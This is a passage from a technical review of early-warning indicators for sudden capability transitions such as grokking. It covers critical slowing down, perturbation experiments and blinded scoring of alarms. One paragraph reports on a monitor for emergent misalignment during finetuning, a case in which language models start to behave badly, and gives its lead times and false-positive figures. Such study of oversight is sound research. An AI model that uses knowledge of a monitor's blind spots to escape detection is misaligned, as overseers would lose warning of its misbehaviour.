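Xu also tried to change the defect directly. On modular arithmetic, pushing the weights in directions that should raise it had no effect on timing, and all 27 runs grokked at about the usual step. At full strength, restricting each update to a few directions that the network had used in an earlier run prevented grokking, but so did restricting updates to random directions. Only the weaker restrictions show that particular directions matter, because they delayed grokking when based on the earlier run's directions but had little effect when based on random ones.

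On Dyck, a single push shortened the time to grok from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, mild noise shortened it to about 8,500 steps, and a large push prevented grokking within the training budget. The ordinary SCAN runs took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so the run with mild noise was only about 11% faster than the fastest of them, not 32% as Xu states. It was also slower than all the ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment, which took between 6,500 and 7,200 steps.

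An indicator can predict a transition without causing it. The interventions are more useful for creating trap runs. An experimenter could artificially raise the defect in a network that can't acquire the capability and check whether the indicator falsely predicts a transition.

### Testing the scaling law

Xu found that lead time grew with the time to grok, according to a power law:

lead time = C × (grokking time)^α

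The fitted exponent α was 1.27 on modular arithmetic, 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on Dyck. An exponent above 1 means that the warning takes up a larger share of training time in slower runs. Xu takes this as evidence that the defect is most useful when training is slow. At the slowest learning rate on SCAN, the alarm came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000, so the warning covered 97% of the time to grok.

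But lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the two sides of the equation share a term and are bound to correlate. Consider an alarm that ignores the network and always goes off at step 500. For transitions at steps 1,700 and 115,000, its lead times would be 1,200 and 114,500. The exponent would be

α = ln(114,500 / 1,200) / ln(115,000 / 1,700) = 1.08

A fixed alarm gives an exponent above 1 because subtracting 500 removes a larger share of a short time to grok than of a long one. In the slow run, its warning would also cover 99.6% of the time to grok.

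The same calculation works on all 11 SCAN runs with an alarm. The first row below is Xu's result, and the other two are new calculations that keep Xu's grokking times but replace the alarm with a fixed step. R² is the share of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, that the fitted law explains.

| Alarm | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | 1.18 | 0.990 |
| Always at step 500 | 1.08 | 0.998 |
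| Always at step 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.986 |

An alarm that uses no information from the network can therefore match the scaling law almost exactly, so the law is not evidence that the defect predicts anything.

A more informative test is whether later transitions have later alarms. In the SCAN runs, grokking times varied by a factor of 68, but alarm times varied by a factor of only about four. Fitting one to the other (again a new calculation) gives an R² of 0.56. When grokking took ten times as long, the alarm came only about twice as late. The learning rate probably explains part of this relationship, since a lower rate delays both the alarm and grokking.

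Comparing runs with the same learning rate removes that influence. At a rate of 0.0005, the alarm went off at step 1,500 in two SCAN runs, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On Dyck, the alarm went off at step 200 in all three runs at a rate of 0.001, and they grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The baseline is the first three measurements, and because Xu measured at least 100 steps apart, step 200 was the third measurement at the latest. The alarm in these runs therefore seems to have gone off almost as soon as it could.

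The defect may still help predict whether a network will grok, if a better threshold can separate the controls, but Xu's results give little reason to think it can predict when grokking will happen.

### Measures that need the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues tracked circuit formation with excluded loss, the training loss after removing the key frequencies. They also used restricted loss, the loss when only those frequencies are kept, which falls as the mechanism becomes able to solve the task on its own.

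Both indicators should move early because they measure the mechanism while it is still forming. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more seeds and found the same three phases each time, although the timing differed. But all these networks grokked, so the repeated runs can't be used to estimate how often the indicators give false alarms. The networks also used different sets of frequencies, so an experimenter can't reuse the set from an earlier network.

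One solution is to measure how strongly a network concentrates on a few frequencies without specifying which ones. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* applied the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to the strengths of the frequencies in the table that represents the input numbers. The coefficient rose while the weight norm fell, before grokking. Using this measure still requires knowing that frequencies matter, but an experimenter can compute it at every checkpoint.

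Truong and colleagues tracked a related score, which measures how closely a network's representations match the angles on a circle. Across five transformers, the score rose from 0.115 at the start of training to about 0.25 while the networks were still memorizing, before they grokked at step 14,260 on average. An alarm that required both a fall in entropy and a rise in this score would not have gone off for their perceptron, whose entropy fell even though the network did not grok.

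Even a measure based on the right mechanism can mislead. Random answers set off the frequency detector in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, and Howe's previous-token indicator for induction heads gave false alarms in the second language he tested.

### A shortlist

Testing more indicators makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance. If each of seven useless indicators has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 52% chance that at least one will pass. With four, the chance is 34%. The list for modular addition could therefore be limited to four indicators, each paired with a run that might make it give a misleading result.

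| Indicator | What it needs | Run that might fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation of the early training loss | Loss curve | Random answers with a high learning rate, which makes the loss oscillate |
| Total weight norm, or the norm of the output weights in a network with layer normalization | Weights | Random answers with weight decay; also a network whose norm is held constant, which can grok without an alarm |
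| Commutator defect | Weights and gradients | The two operations that did not grok in Xu's experiments |
| Concentration on a few frequencies | Weights, and the knowledge that the network adds using frequencies | Random answers, which fooled an earlier frequency detector |

Each indicator also has to beat two simple forecasts. One always raises the alarm at a fixed step, which the experimenter chooses using the first batch of runs. The other uses only the training settings to predict when the transition will happen.

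Synergy, the local learning coefficient, and the reconstruction error that Wang, Ying and Kanamori used could be tested on a smaller set of runs, as a separate exploratory study. The reconstruction error can be computed from the network's output probabilities alone. The dimensional measure is unsuitable for this kind of test because it has no value for an individual run.

For each indicator, the experimenter should write down the expected direction of change as well as the threshold. Notsawo and colleagues say that either a positive or a negative correlation between oscillation and generalization could be informative. That's reasonable when exploring, but if the experimenter accepts either direction after the results are in, the indicator has two chances to succeed.

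## Whether critical slowing down should be expected during training

None of the four indicators on that shortlist measures how quickly a network recovers from a disturbance, which is the quantity to measure according to the theory behind the ecologists' experiments. Critical slowing down is attractive because the argument for it is general. It applies to a lake, a population or a network if certain conditions hold, but training often doesn't meet them.

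### Where the signal comes from

Let x be the distance between some quantity and its resting value, such as how far a population is above or below its usual size. The system pulls x back towards zero while random disturbances keep pushing it away:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here λ is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the disturbances, and dW is a random push that averages zero and has variance dt. In a short time dt, recovery lowers the average of x² by 2λ dt times its current value, and the disturbances raise it by σ² dt. The two effects balance when the average of x², which is the variance, equals σ²/(2λ).

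Later pushes are unrelated to the present value of x, so two readings are correlated only through the part of x that has not yet decayed. After a time Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of x remains, and this fraction is the autocorrelation. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 and Δt is 1, the variance rises from 0.5σ² to 5σ², the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the time a disturbance takes to halve rises from 0.7 to 6.9.

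The reason to expect λ to fall comes from the simplest kind of tipping point, called a fold:

dx/dt = r + x²

In this equation, x is the quantity itself and r represents outside conditions, such as the dose of copper. While r is negative, the system has a stable resting value at −√(−r) and an unstable one at +√(−r), above which x grows without limit. Near the stable value, λ equals 2√(−r), so it is 1 when r is −0.25 and 0.1 when r is −0.0025. When r reaches zero, the two resting values merge and disappear.

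The argument assumes that the system sits at a stable state, that conditions change slowly enough for it to stay there, that the disturbances are too weak to push it over the boundary, and that the change in conditions brings λ to zero.

### Jumps without slowing

If r stays at −0.25, the boundary is one unit from the stable value, and a run of random pushes can carry the system across it. The recovery rate stays at 1, so there is no slowing to detect. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several such cases. One analysis of 25 abrupt climate changes in the last glacial period found no slowing before them and attributed them to random variation in the climate, though a later analysis disagreed.

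The same review describes other failures. In a model of prey whose numbers fluctuate chaotically, the variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes them out. In a model with juveniles, adults and predators, the warning appears only in the number of juveniles, and only when random disturbances affect juveniles alone.

Neural networks can jump between stable states through noise alone. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a deep linear network with 170 weights on data with two features. From random starting weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs. They also used a stronger penalty on large weights to obtain a network that had learned only one feature. When they lowered the penalty and trained from those weights, the network stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned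 the other feature.

The network escapes because each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to the gradient. Ersoy and Wiesner found that the logarithm of the waiting time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore squares the factor by which the barrier lengthens the wait, so a hundredfold delay becomes a ten-thousandfold one. The settings did not change before the escape, so the theory predicts no critical slowing down. Whether ordinary grokking works this way is unsettled, because these networks were linear, they could not memorize their examples, and the experimenters put them in the trap.

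### How fast the conditions change

A system cannot follow its resting state if that state moves too quickly. If r in the fold equation rises at a constant rate v, λ falls at a rate of 2v/λ. The system stops following its resting state when λ changes substantially within the recovery time, 1/λ, which happens at roughly λ = (2v)^(1/3). At v = 0.0005, the system follows until λ is about 0.1, and the autocorrelation can reach 0.90. At v = 0.5, it stops following when λ is about 1, before any slowing can be measured.

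Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated populations under increasing harvesting. They used two models, one in which the population collapses at a fold and one in which its equilibrium size shrinks smoothly to zero. They ran 100 populations at each of 11 speeds of increase, including zero. In the fold model, the nonzero speeds raised the harvesting rate by 0.01 to 0.1 per time step. Without random disturbances, harvesting would exceed the population's maximum growth after about 2,500 steps at the slowest nonzero speed and 250 at the fastest.

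For every population they calculated five indicators in a moving window, then scored each indicator's trend with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the indicator only rises, −1 if it only falls and about 0 if it has no trend. Over the whole record up to ten steps before collapse, slow harvesting gave stronger signals than fast harvesting because it left more readings. Over the last 240 readings alone, fast harvesting gave stronger signals because the population changed more in that span. The exception was the standard deviation in the second model, which hardly depended on harvesting speed.

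The populations with no harvesting had trends centred on zero, as expected, but the trends varied much more in the short records. A strong trend over 240 readings could therefore be a false alarm. Both analyses also relied on counting back from a known collapse, which is impossible while a run is still in progress.

Raising the learning rate to make a capability appear sooner creates the same problem, because the transition comes after fewer steps and leaves fewer measurements. A fair test would include several training speeds and compare the indicator over equal numbers of measurements as well as over whole runs.

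### The experimenter sets the recovery rate

In training, the recovery rate and the noise partly depend on settings. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* works out the variance for a system that moves in separate steps, and the result is easy to apply to a single weight near the bottom of a valley in the loss. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) multiplies the distance from rest by a fixed factor at each step. For the weight, that factor is 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the valley. If the gradient for one example has variance s² and the batch size is B, the variance of the weight is

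ηs² / [Bh(2 − ηh)]

The table starts from η = 0.1 and h = 1 and changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Autocorrelation from one step to the next | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature falls to 0.1 | 0.90 to 0.99 | Rises about tenfold |
| Learning rate falls to 0.01 | 0.90 to 0.99 | Falls to about a tenth |
| Batch size halves | Stays at 0.90 | Doubles |

Critical slowing down would come from a change in the curvature of the loss, but training settings can also make an indicator rise. An indicator based only on autocorrelation would rise when the learning rate is lowered, which many training programs do on a schedule, and one based only on variance would rise if the batch size fell. An experimenter can keep both settings constant, or use a scheduled drop in the learning rate to build a trap run.

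### Whether a plateau is a resting state

In the deep linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, small features keep growing while the loss curve is flat. Each grows in proportion to its size, so any disturbance to it grows as well. Doubling the size of a feature of strength 1 early on brings the transition forward by about 0.35τ, where τ is again one divided by the learning rate. In the earlier notation, λ is negative throughout the plateau, so there is no recovery that could slow down.

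Such a plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the network is stable in some directions and unstable in others. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how a network trained from small weights moves from one saddle point to the next, with a long plateau near each and a sharp drop in loss between them. Researchers have proved this for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but not for deep networks in general. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) followed a network with four parameters for two million steps. The network stayed near a saddle region for a time, moved to a nearly optimal solution, and then drifted into overfitting.

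The plateau before grokking also seems to be a slow passage. Xu found that a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation in the weights' path and describes the plateau as movement along a slow, low-dimensional surface. Lin and Wang give more direct evidence from experiments in which they briefly changed the weight decay. One of their networks fitted its training examples at epoch 375 and generalized at about epoch 9,600. Changes made before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on when it generalized. After that, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger temporary increases in weight decay brought generalization forward more, and larger decreases delayed it more.

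A system at a stable resting state would have recovered from the change long before it generalized, but in these networks the effect lasted for thousands of epochs. The networks did recover in one respect, because late changes no longer sent them to a distinctly different solution, as measured by the rise in test loss on a straight line between the changed and unchanged networks. So a disturbance across the training path seems to die away, while one along the path changes when the network arrives at its solution. Recovery across the path could still slow down before the transition, but neither the theory nor these experiments give a reason to expect it.

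### Abrupt learning without a tipping point

In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) solved a case in which the loss falls abruptly although the system never crosses a tipping point. They studied recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, so that activity changes over time while they handle a single input. The networks had to keep their output at 0 for a time T and then switch it to 1.

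Their simplest model is the fold equation, dx/dt = r + x², with r positive, so that x has no resting value. Starting from zero, x grows slowly at first and then diverges at time π/(2√r), which triggers the switch. The slow period is called the "ghost" of the resting values that exist when r is negative. Training adjusts r to make the switch happen at time T, which requires r = π²/(4T²). While the switch comes too early, the loss is T minus the switch time.

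With T = 100, Dinc and colleagues started r at ten times its target, which put the switch at about 32 and the loss at 68. Solving their learning rule shows that the loss reaches zero around epoch 1,500, with most of the drop in the last tenth of that time. The loss has fallen only to 64 at the halfway point and is still about 50 after 90% of the time. The drop speeds up because the gradient is about 32 times larger at the target than at the start.

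Because r stayed positive throughout, the number of resting values never changed. Activity within each trial slowed, delaying the switch from time 32 to time 100, but this slowing was the ability being learned. Measuring it gave no information beyond the loss, which is 100 minus the time of the switch.

A tipping point did appear when training failed. In a network of 100 neurons on the same task, a higher learning rate pushed the activity through a fold, a resting state formed, and the gradient nearly vanished, so the network could no longer learn. In the simple model, training fails above a learning rate of 3π⁴/(32T⁵), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ at T = 100. An alarm for the fold would therefore have warned of a failure to learn.

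### Slowing measured in networks

Several groups have measured slowing that resembles critical slowing down, but not in quantities that would test it as a warning sign. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) trained a linear classifier on noisy points that all had the same label, so the correct solution is to give every point that label. However, if all the training points lie on one side of some boundary through the origin, the classifier relies partly on that boundary and never generalizes perfectly. In large datasets, such a boundary almost always exists when each point has more than half as many coordinates as there are training points.

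When the ratio is just below a half, training stays near the overfitted solution before reaching the correct one. The delay between 90% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy grows without limit as the ratio approaches a half, which Beck and colleagues liken to critical slowing down. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also found extra delay near this kind of boundary. An experimenter can use the ratio to predict a long delay, as with the batch-size formula for induction heads. But the ratio is constant during a run, so it can't serve as an indicator, which has to change during the delay.

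In *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, Hertz and Tyrcha (2025) trained networks of different widths on Bach chorales. Networks below a critical width w_c could not reach a given training loss. Above it, the time needed to reach that loss was roughly proportional to 1/(w − w_c), where w is the network's width. For two layers and the lowest target loss, w_c was about 64, so by this law a network of width 68 needs six to seven times as long as one of width 90.

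Each of these times comes from a separate run, and again the width did not change within it. The networks did not acquire a delayed ability either. Wherever Hertz and Tyrcha checked the test loss, it reached its lowest point early and then rose. A more serious problem for an indicator is that, within single runs, the weights of networks too narrow to fit the data kept slowing down with no transition ahead. The distance the weights drifted after a given moment depended only on the later training time divided by the time already elapsed, so a network that had trained for 1,000 units of time needed another 1,000 to drift as far as it had between 100 and 200.

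In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) measured slowing in generated text. They used a Pythia model with 160 million weights and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. They labelled each word with its part of speech and measured how much the appearance of one proper noun affected the chance of others later in the text. At high temperatures the effect faded quickly with distance, and at low ones it persisted. Near a temperature of 1, a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only about 37%.

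The experimenters repeated the measurement on partly trained versions of the model. The pattern was absent at step 16 and close to that of the finished model by step 128 of 143,000. "Time" in this experiment is the position of a word in the text, and they moved the model towards the critical point by changing the temperature after training stopped. The slowing therefore describes what the model can already write at a checkpoint. After it appears, it does not indicate which ability will come next, or when.

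Another fluctuation measure also peaks too late to be a precursor. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) switched off neurons at random and found that the variance of test accuracy had a local peak during grokking. Accuracy can vary most when it is far from both 0% and 100%, so a peak in the middle of the jump is unsurprising.

### Disturbing the weights directly

An experimenter can measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from variance. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) describe most of the procedure in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a partly trained network, added a small amount of noise to the weights of one copy, trained both copies on identical batches, and compared them at the end. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge, but this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same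 pattern in image classifiers in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. In one classifier, tiny disturbances before about step 2,500 led to a different solution, but later ones had far less effect.

These studies measured how far apart the networks ended up. A test of slowing would measure how long the gap takes to close, and could work like this for modular addition:

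1. Every 500 steps, save the complete state of the run, as Lin and Wang did. This includes the optimizer's running averages, the random-number generator and the order of the data.
2. Make five copies and add a different small disturbance to each. Check on a few runs that halving the disturbance halves the gap; otherwise it is too large for the theory.
3. Train each copy for 1,000 steps on the batches that the original run receives, and record the gap at every step.
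4. Fit the gap to exp(−λt) and record λ, or record that the gap grew.

All copies have to run on the same device with the same number of threads, because Ootani's experiments showed that rounding alone can change whether a small network groks. An extra, undisturbed copy should match the original exactly.

A random disturbance to a network with 11,856 weights, the size Ootani used, has on average under 1% of its length in any one direction, so if recovery slows in only one direction, the effect will barely show in the gap in the weights. Half of the disturbances could instead follow the gradient of a random batch, which Kwok and colleagues used to test the directions that training is most likely to explore. The gap in the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs is also worth recording, because some changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged.

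Weight decay makes a disturbance shrink even in a direction where the loss is flat. The common optimizer AdamW reduces it at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the disturbance falls to 37% in about 1,000 steps, and at a weight decay of 0.1 it takes about 10,000. Weaker weight decay also delays grokking, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* links the grokking time to the same product of learning rate and weight decay. Recovery time and grokking time would therefore rise together across configurations even if recovery never slowed within a run, so a test for critical slowing down has to compare earlier and later readings from the same run.

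The control runs would use the same settings with a random answer for each pair of numbers. If recovery slows in these runs too, the likely cause is the ordinary slowing with age that Hertz and Tyrcha found. A scheduled drop in the learning rate would make a good trap run. The experimenter should also check the procedure on a simulated fold, where the measured λ should follow 2√(−r), and on the deep linear network, where the disturbance to a feature should grow.

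For a run of 10,000 steps, this design adds 20 rounds of 5 copies at 1,000 steps each, or ten times the original training. At Ootani's 67 seconds per run, that comes to about 12 minutes per network. Waiting for each reading also shortens the warning. A disturbance at step 6,000 gives a recovery rate only at step 7,000, so the alarm must be dated to step 7,000. If recovery does slow down, each reading will take longer as the transition approaches.

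## Blinding the test and scoring the forecasts

An experimenter who computes an indicator after seeing how the runs ended still has many small decisions to make, such as how much to smooth the readings, where the baseline ends, and which of two rises counts as the alarm. Any of these decisions can unintentionally favour the indicator. The remedy is to make them before the test runs exist and to hide the outcomes from whoever raises the alarms.

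Public contests in seizure prediction already do part of this. *Supervised filters for EEG signal in naturally occurring epilepsy forecasting* describes one that used ten-minute brain recordings from five dogs and two people. The organizers numbered the training clips in sequence but gave out the test clips in random order. Clips labeled as preceding a seizure ended five minutes before it began, so entrants could not score by detecting a seizure already under way. *Engineering nonlinear epileptic biomarkers using deep learning and Benford's law* describes another contest on the same website, in which the test data stayed private and the website graded the entries.

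### Three parties

A blind test of training runs needs a trainer, a forecaster and a scorer, who could be three people in one laboratory.

1. The forecaster writes the alarm rule as a program with every constant filled in. The scorer writes a second program that dates the transitions and computes the results. They deposit both with an outside registry, along with a statement of what result would count as failure.
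2. The scorer draws the seeds and settings of the test runs at random and gives the list only to the trainer. The list includes control runs of every kind, in numbers that the forecaster doesn't know.
3. The trainer trains every run to the same length, gives it a random name, and removes the settings and the test accuracy from the forecaster's copy of the record. The trainer then sends the scorer a hash of the outcomes, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
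4. The forecaster receives each run one reading at a time. After each reading, the program either stays silent or raises an alarm and gives the range of steps in which it expects the transition. It may raise one alarm per run and can't withdraw it. The forecaster learns nothing about the outcomes until the last run is over.
5. The trainer opens the outcomes. The scorer checks them against the hash, runs the scoring program once, and publishes the result for every run.

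The rule in step 4 follows Howe, whose forecasters are given the record only up to the current step and may raise one alarm. Without the one-alarm limit, a program could raise ten alarms in every run, and one of them would usually be well timed.

Howe did all three jobs himself. He recorded each rule in a public code repository before the data existed, and he acknowledges that no third party held the registration. An outside registry gives a more trustworthy date than a repository the author controls. Even with an outside registry, the author could have trained the test runs in private before registering the rule, so the scorer should draw the seeds only after the rule is frozen.

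### How the outcomes leak

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The 20 papers it brought together documented errors affecting 329 studies across 17 fields, and all 20 found leakage.

In a test of warnings, smoothing is the easiest leak to miss. Suppose the trainer takes a reading every 100 steps and the forecaster averages each one with the two before it and the two after it. The smoothed value at step 3,000 then includes the readings from steps 3,100 and 3,200. If that value crosses the threshold and the forecaster dates the alarm to step 3,000, the alarm is dated 200 steps before anyone could have raised it. The average should use only the current reading and earlier ones. Dividing a curve by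 its maximum over the whole run also brings in later readings, as does filling a gap by drawing a line to the next reading. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, gives a related example: normalizing the training and test data together lets information about the test set into the training set.

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) uses the term temporal leakage for cases where a model meant to predict the future learns from examples later than some of those in the test. A simple check for it here is to run the alarm program on a record that stops at step 3,000, then on the complete record. The output up to step 3,000 should be identical in both runs.

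The length of a file can also show whether a network made the transition. Wang and colleagues stopped training 1,000 steps after a network reached 99% accuracy and trained the others to step 6,000. Networks with a weight decay of 1 reached 99% at step 3,398 on average, so their records would end at about step 4,400, and anyone who received complete files could pick them out by size. Checkpoints saved more often near the transition also reveal the outcome, as do file names that follow the order of the settings.

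A leak is harder to close when the configuration determines the outcome, as weight decay seems nearly to have done in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Deleting the setting from the file does not help much, because the size of the weights still reflects it. The best protection is again to use configurations in which some runs make the transition and others don't.

Finally, an input can be a stand-in for the outcome. *REFORMS* mentions a medical model whose inputs included whether a patient had been prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor might prescribe only after suspecting the illness. In training, test accuracy is the obvious equivalent, and *ILDR* is a subtler one. It measures how far apart a network places examples with different answers, relative to the spread among examples with the same answer. It uses held-out examples and their correct answers, the same kind of data used to date the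 transition, so its alarm may sometimes detect the start of the rise in accuracy instead of predicting it. In five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%.

### Detection, false alarms and lead time

The detection rate is the share of runs with a transition in which the alarm came before the transition. A late alarm counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of control runs in which an alarm occurred.

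Lead time can be calculated only for runs that had both an alarm and a transition. An average over early alarms alone hides the late ones, so the scorer should report the whole spread. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports it for a monitor of emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model behave badly on others. Of 36 held-out runs, 24 both raised an alarm and crossed the danger level, set at a 6% rate of misaligned behaviour. Four alarms came early, 16 at the crossing and four late, so the median lead was zero. The false-positive rate was only 2%, but it was calculated over individual checkpoints. All five false positives came from runs that crossed the level later, so a scorer who counted whole runs might have called them early warnings. The scoring program has to specify in advance how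 to count such alarms.

Lowering an alarm threshold catches more transitions but also sets off more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a transition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

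Boettiger and Hastings brought these error rates into the study of ecological warning signals with *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). They wrote that earlier methods rarely came with an expected error rate. They also objected to the usual significance test, which fixes a low rate of false alarms and puts less weight on misses, because for a catastrophe this amounts to preferring a missed collapse to a false alarm.

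They had single records without controls, so they simulated the controls. They fitted two equations to each record, one for a stable system and one for a system drifting towards a fold, and generated 500 artificial records from each. They counted how often each of two indicators could distinguish the two sets. One was a rising trend in variance, and the other was a comparison of how well the two equations fitted the record. The last two columns give the share of approaching collapses that each indicator detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

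| Record | Readings | Rising variance | Comparison of fitted equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| One water-flea population from Drake and Griffen's experiment | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core, before one climate shift | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Variance was useless on the two real records, because an alarm that went off at random in 5% of records would also catch 5% of collapses. Boettiger and Hastings describe their set-up as a best case, because the artificial collapses followed the kind of equation that the theory assumes. The set-up particularly favours the second indicator, which fits those same equations.

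### Wang, Ying and Kanamori's test

Wang and colleagues report error rates and lead times for their grokking indicator together, which few studies do. The indicator is a residual, the part of a network's behaviour that a simple model fails to reproduce. Every two steps, they take the logarithms of the network's probabilities for the correct answers to 100 training examples and summarize them by 19 quantiles, the levels below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the values lie. Within each window of 500 steps, they join several consecutive summaries into one long list of numbers and find the fixed linear rule that best turns each list into the next. They keep the rule's leading components, run it forward from the start of the window, and measure the gap between its path and the real one:

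residual = √(sum of squared gaps) / √(sum of squared real values)

A small residual means that the network's answers are changing in a regular way, and a large one means that no single linear rule describes the window well. Wang and colleagues expect a large residual near a transition.

They set the alarm threshold by rule of thumb, at ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows, and did not tune it on the test runs. The test used seeds 46 to 49, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. They left out the networks with a weight decay of 2, which generalized early, and chose the cutoff between early generalization and grokking after seeing a gap in the data. In a blind test, the scorer would set that cutoff before seeing the data.

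| Alarm rule | Detected | False alarms | Median lead | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps | 31% |
| Above 10 times baseline in two windows (the chosen rule) | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps | 40% |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported | 40% |

The AUROC was about 0.93. With five grokking runs and 12 others, there are 60 possible pairs, so the grokking run had the higher score in 56 of them. But an ROC curve that passes through the table's 80% detection rate at 50% false alarms can have an area of at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.90. The AUROC must therefore come from a different scoring method from the table's. The ranking probably ignores timing and gives credit for alarms that came after the transition.

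Wang and colleagues give a 95% interval for the median lead of 142 to 2,426 steps. They repeatedly resampled the four successful runs with replacement and recomputed the median each time. With only four values, such an interval stretches from the smallest to the largest. For all grokking runs with an alarm, they give a median of 574 steps and an interval from −226 to 2,426. Together these figures imply that the five leads were about 2,426, 1,562, 574, 142 and −226 steps. The negative lead is the miss, because that alarm came after the transition.

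A lead of 142 steps is also shorter than the window that produced it. The forecaster can't compute the residual until the window ends, so an alarm dated to the middle of the window would be dated 250 steps before anyone could have raised it. With a lead this short, whether the alarm counts can depend on the dating convention.

On the other seeds, 42 to 45, which gave five grokking runs and 11 others, the same rule never fired. Over both groups it caught four of ten transitions and raised six false alarms in 23 controls. Wang and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to the choice of seeds and do not claim to have calibrated the threshold. They present the residual as a way to locate periods worth examining, which is a reasonable use for it. Using it as an alarm would require testing on many more runs, because the 95% intervals on the main test are 28% to 99.5% for detection and 21% to 79%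 for false alarms.

### How often an alarm is right

As with the collapsing populations, the chance that an alarm is right depends on how common transitions are. If a share π of runs have a transition, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, that chance is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

In the test on seeds 46 to 49, four alarms were correct and six were false, so an alarm was right 40% of the time. Grokking runs made up 29% of that test, so an alarm raised the probability of a transition only from 29% to 40%. If only 5% of runs had a transition, with the same hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.5, correct alarms would occur in 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of all runs and false alarms in 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. An alarm would then be right about 8% of the time. The strict rule in the last row of the table gives the same figure because it halves both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

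If 5% of runs have a transition and a detector catches 80% of them, the same formula shows that its false-alarm rate must be at most 4.2% for at least half of its alarms to be right. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes 70 control runs with no alarms.

In a test, the experimenter chooses π, the share of runs with a transition, but in practice this share may be unknown. A published result should therefore give D and F so that readers can use their own value of π.

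### Forecasting when the transition will come

An alarm is more useful if it forecasts when the transition will happen, and that forecast needs a margin of error. Howe uses split-conformal calibration, which turns past forecast errors into an interval without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The experimenter first fixes a forecast, for example that the transition comes 1,000 steps after the alarm, and then measures how far it misses on a separate set of calibration runs with known transitions.

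*Conformalized Deep Splines for Optimal and Efficient Prediction Sets* (2023) gives the rule for setting the margin on either side of a forecast. To cover a share 1 − α of future cases, the errors from n calibration runs are sorted from smallest to largest, and the margin is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 15 runs and a target of 90%, the position is 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, which rounds up to 15, so the margin is the largest error. If that error is 150 steps, an alarm at step 4,000 that forecasts a transition at step 5,000 gives an interval from step 4,850 to step 5,150.

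So one unusual run can set the width of the interval. If the worst miss had been 600 steps, the interval would be four times as wide, even with the other 14 errors unchanged. With nine to 18 calibration runs, the 90% rule uses the largest error, and with 19 it uses the second largest. The rule can't be used with fewer than nine runs. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) notes that n has to be at least (1 − α)/α, which is nine when α is 0.1.

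The 90% is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs, and a particular set can do worse. If an interval is built on the largest of 15 errors, its true coverage falls below 90% only when all 15 lie among the smallest 90% of the forecast's errors. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. The chance that the coverage is below 80% is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. More runs narrow this uncertainty. With 99 calibration runs, the coverage varies by about 3 percentage points around 90%, according to the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

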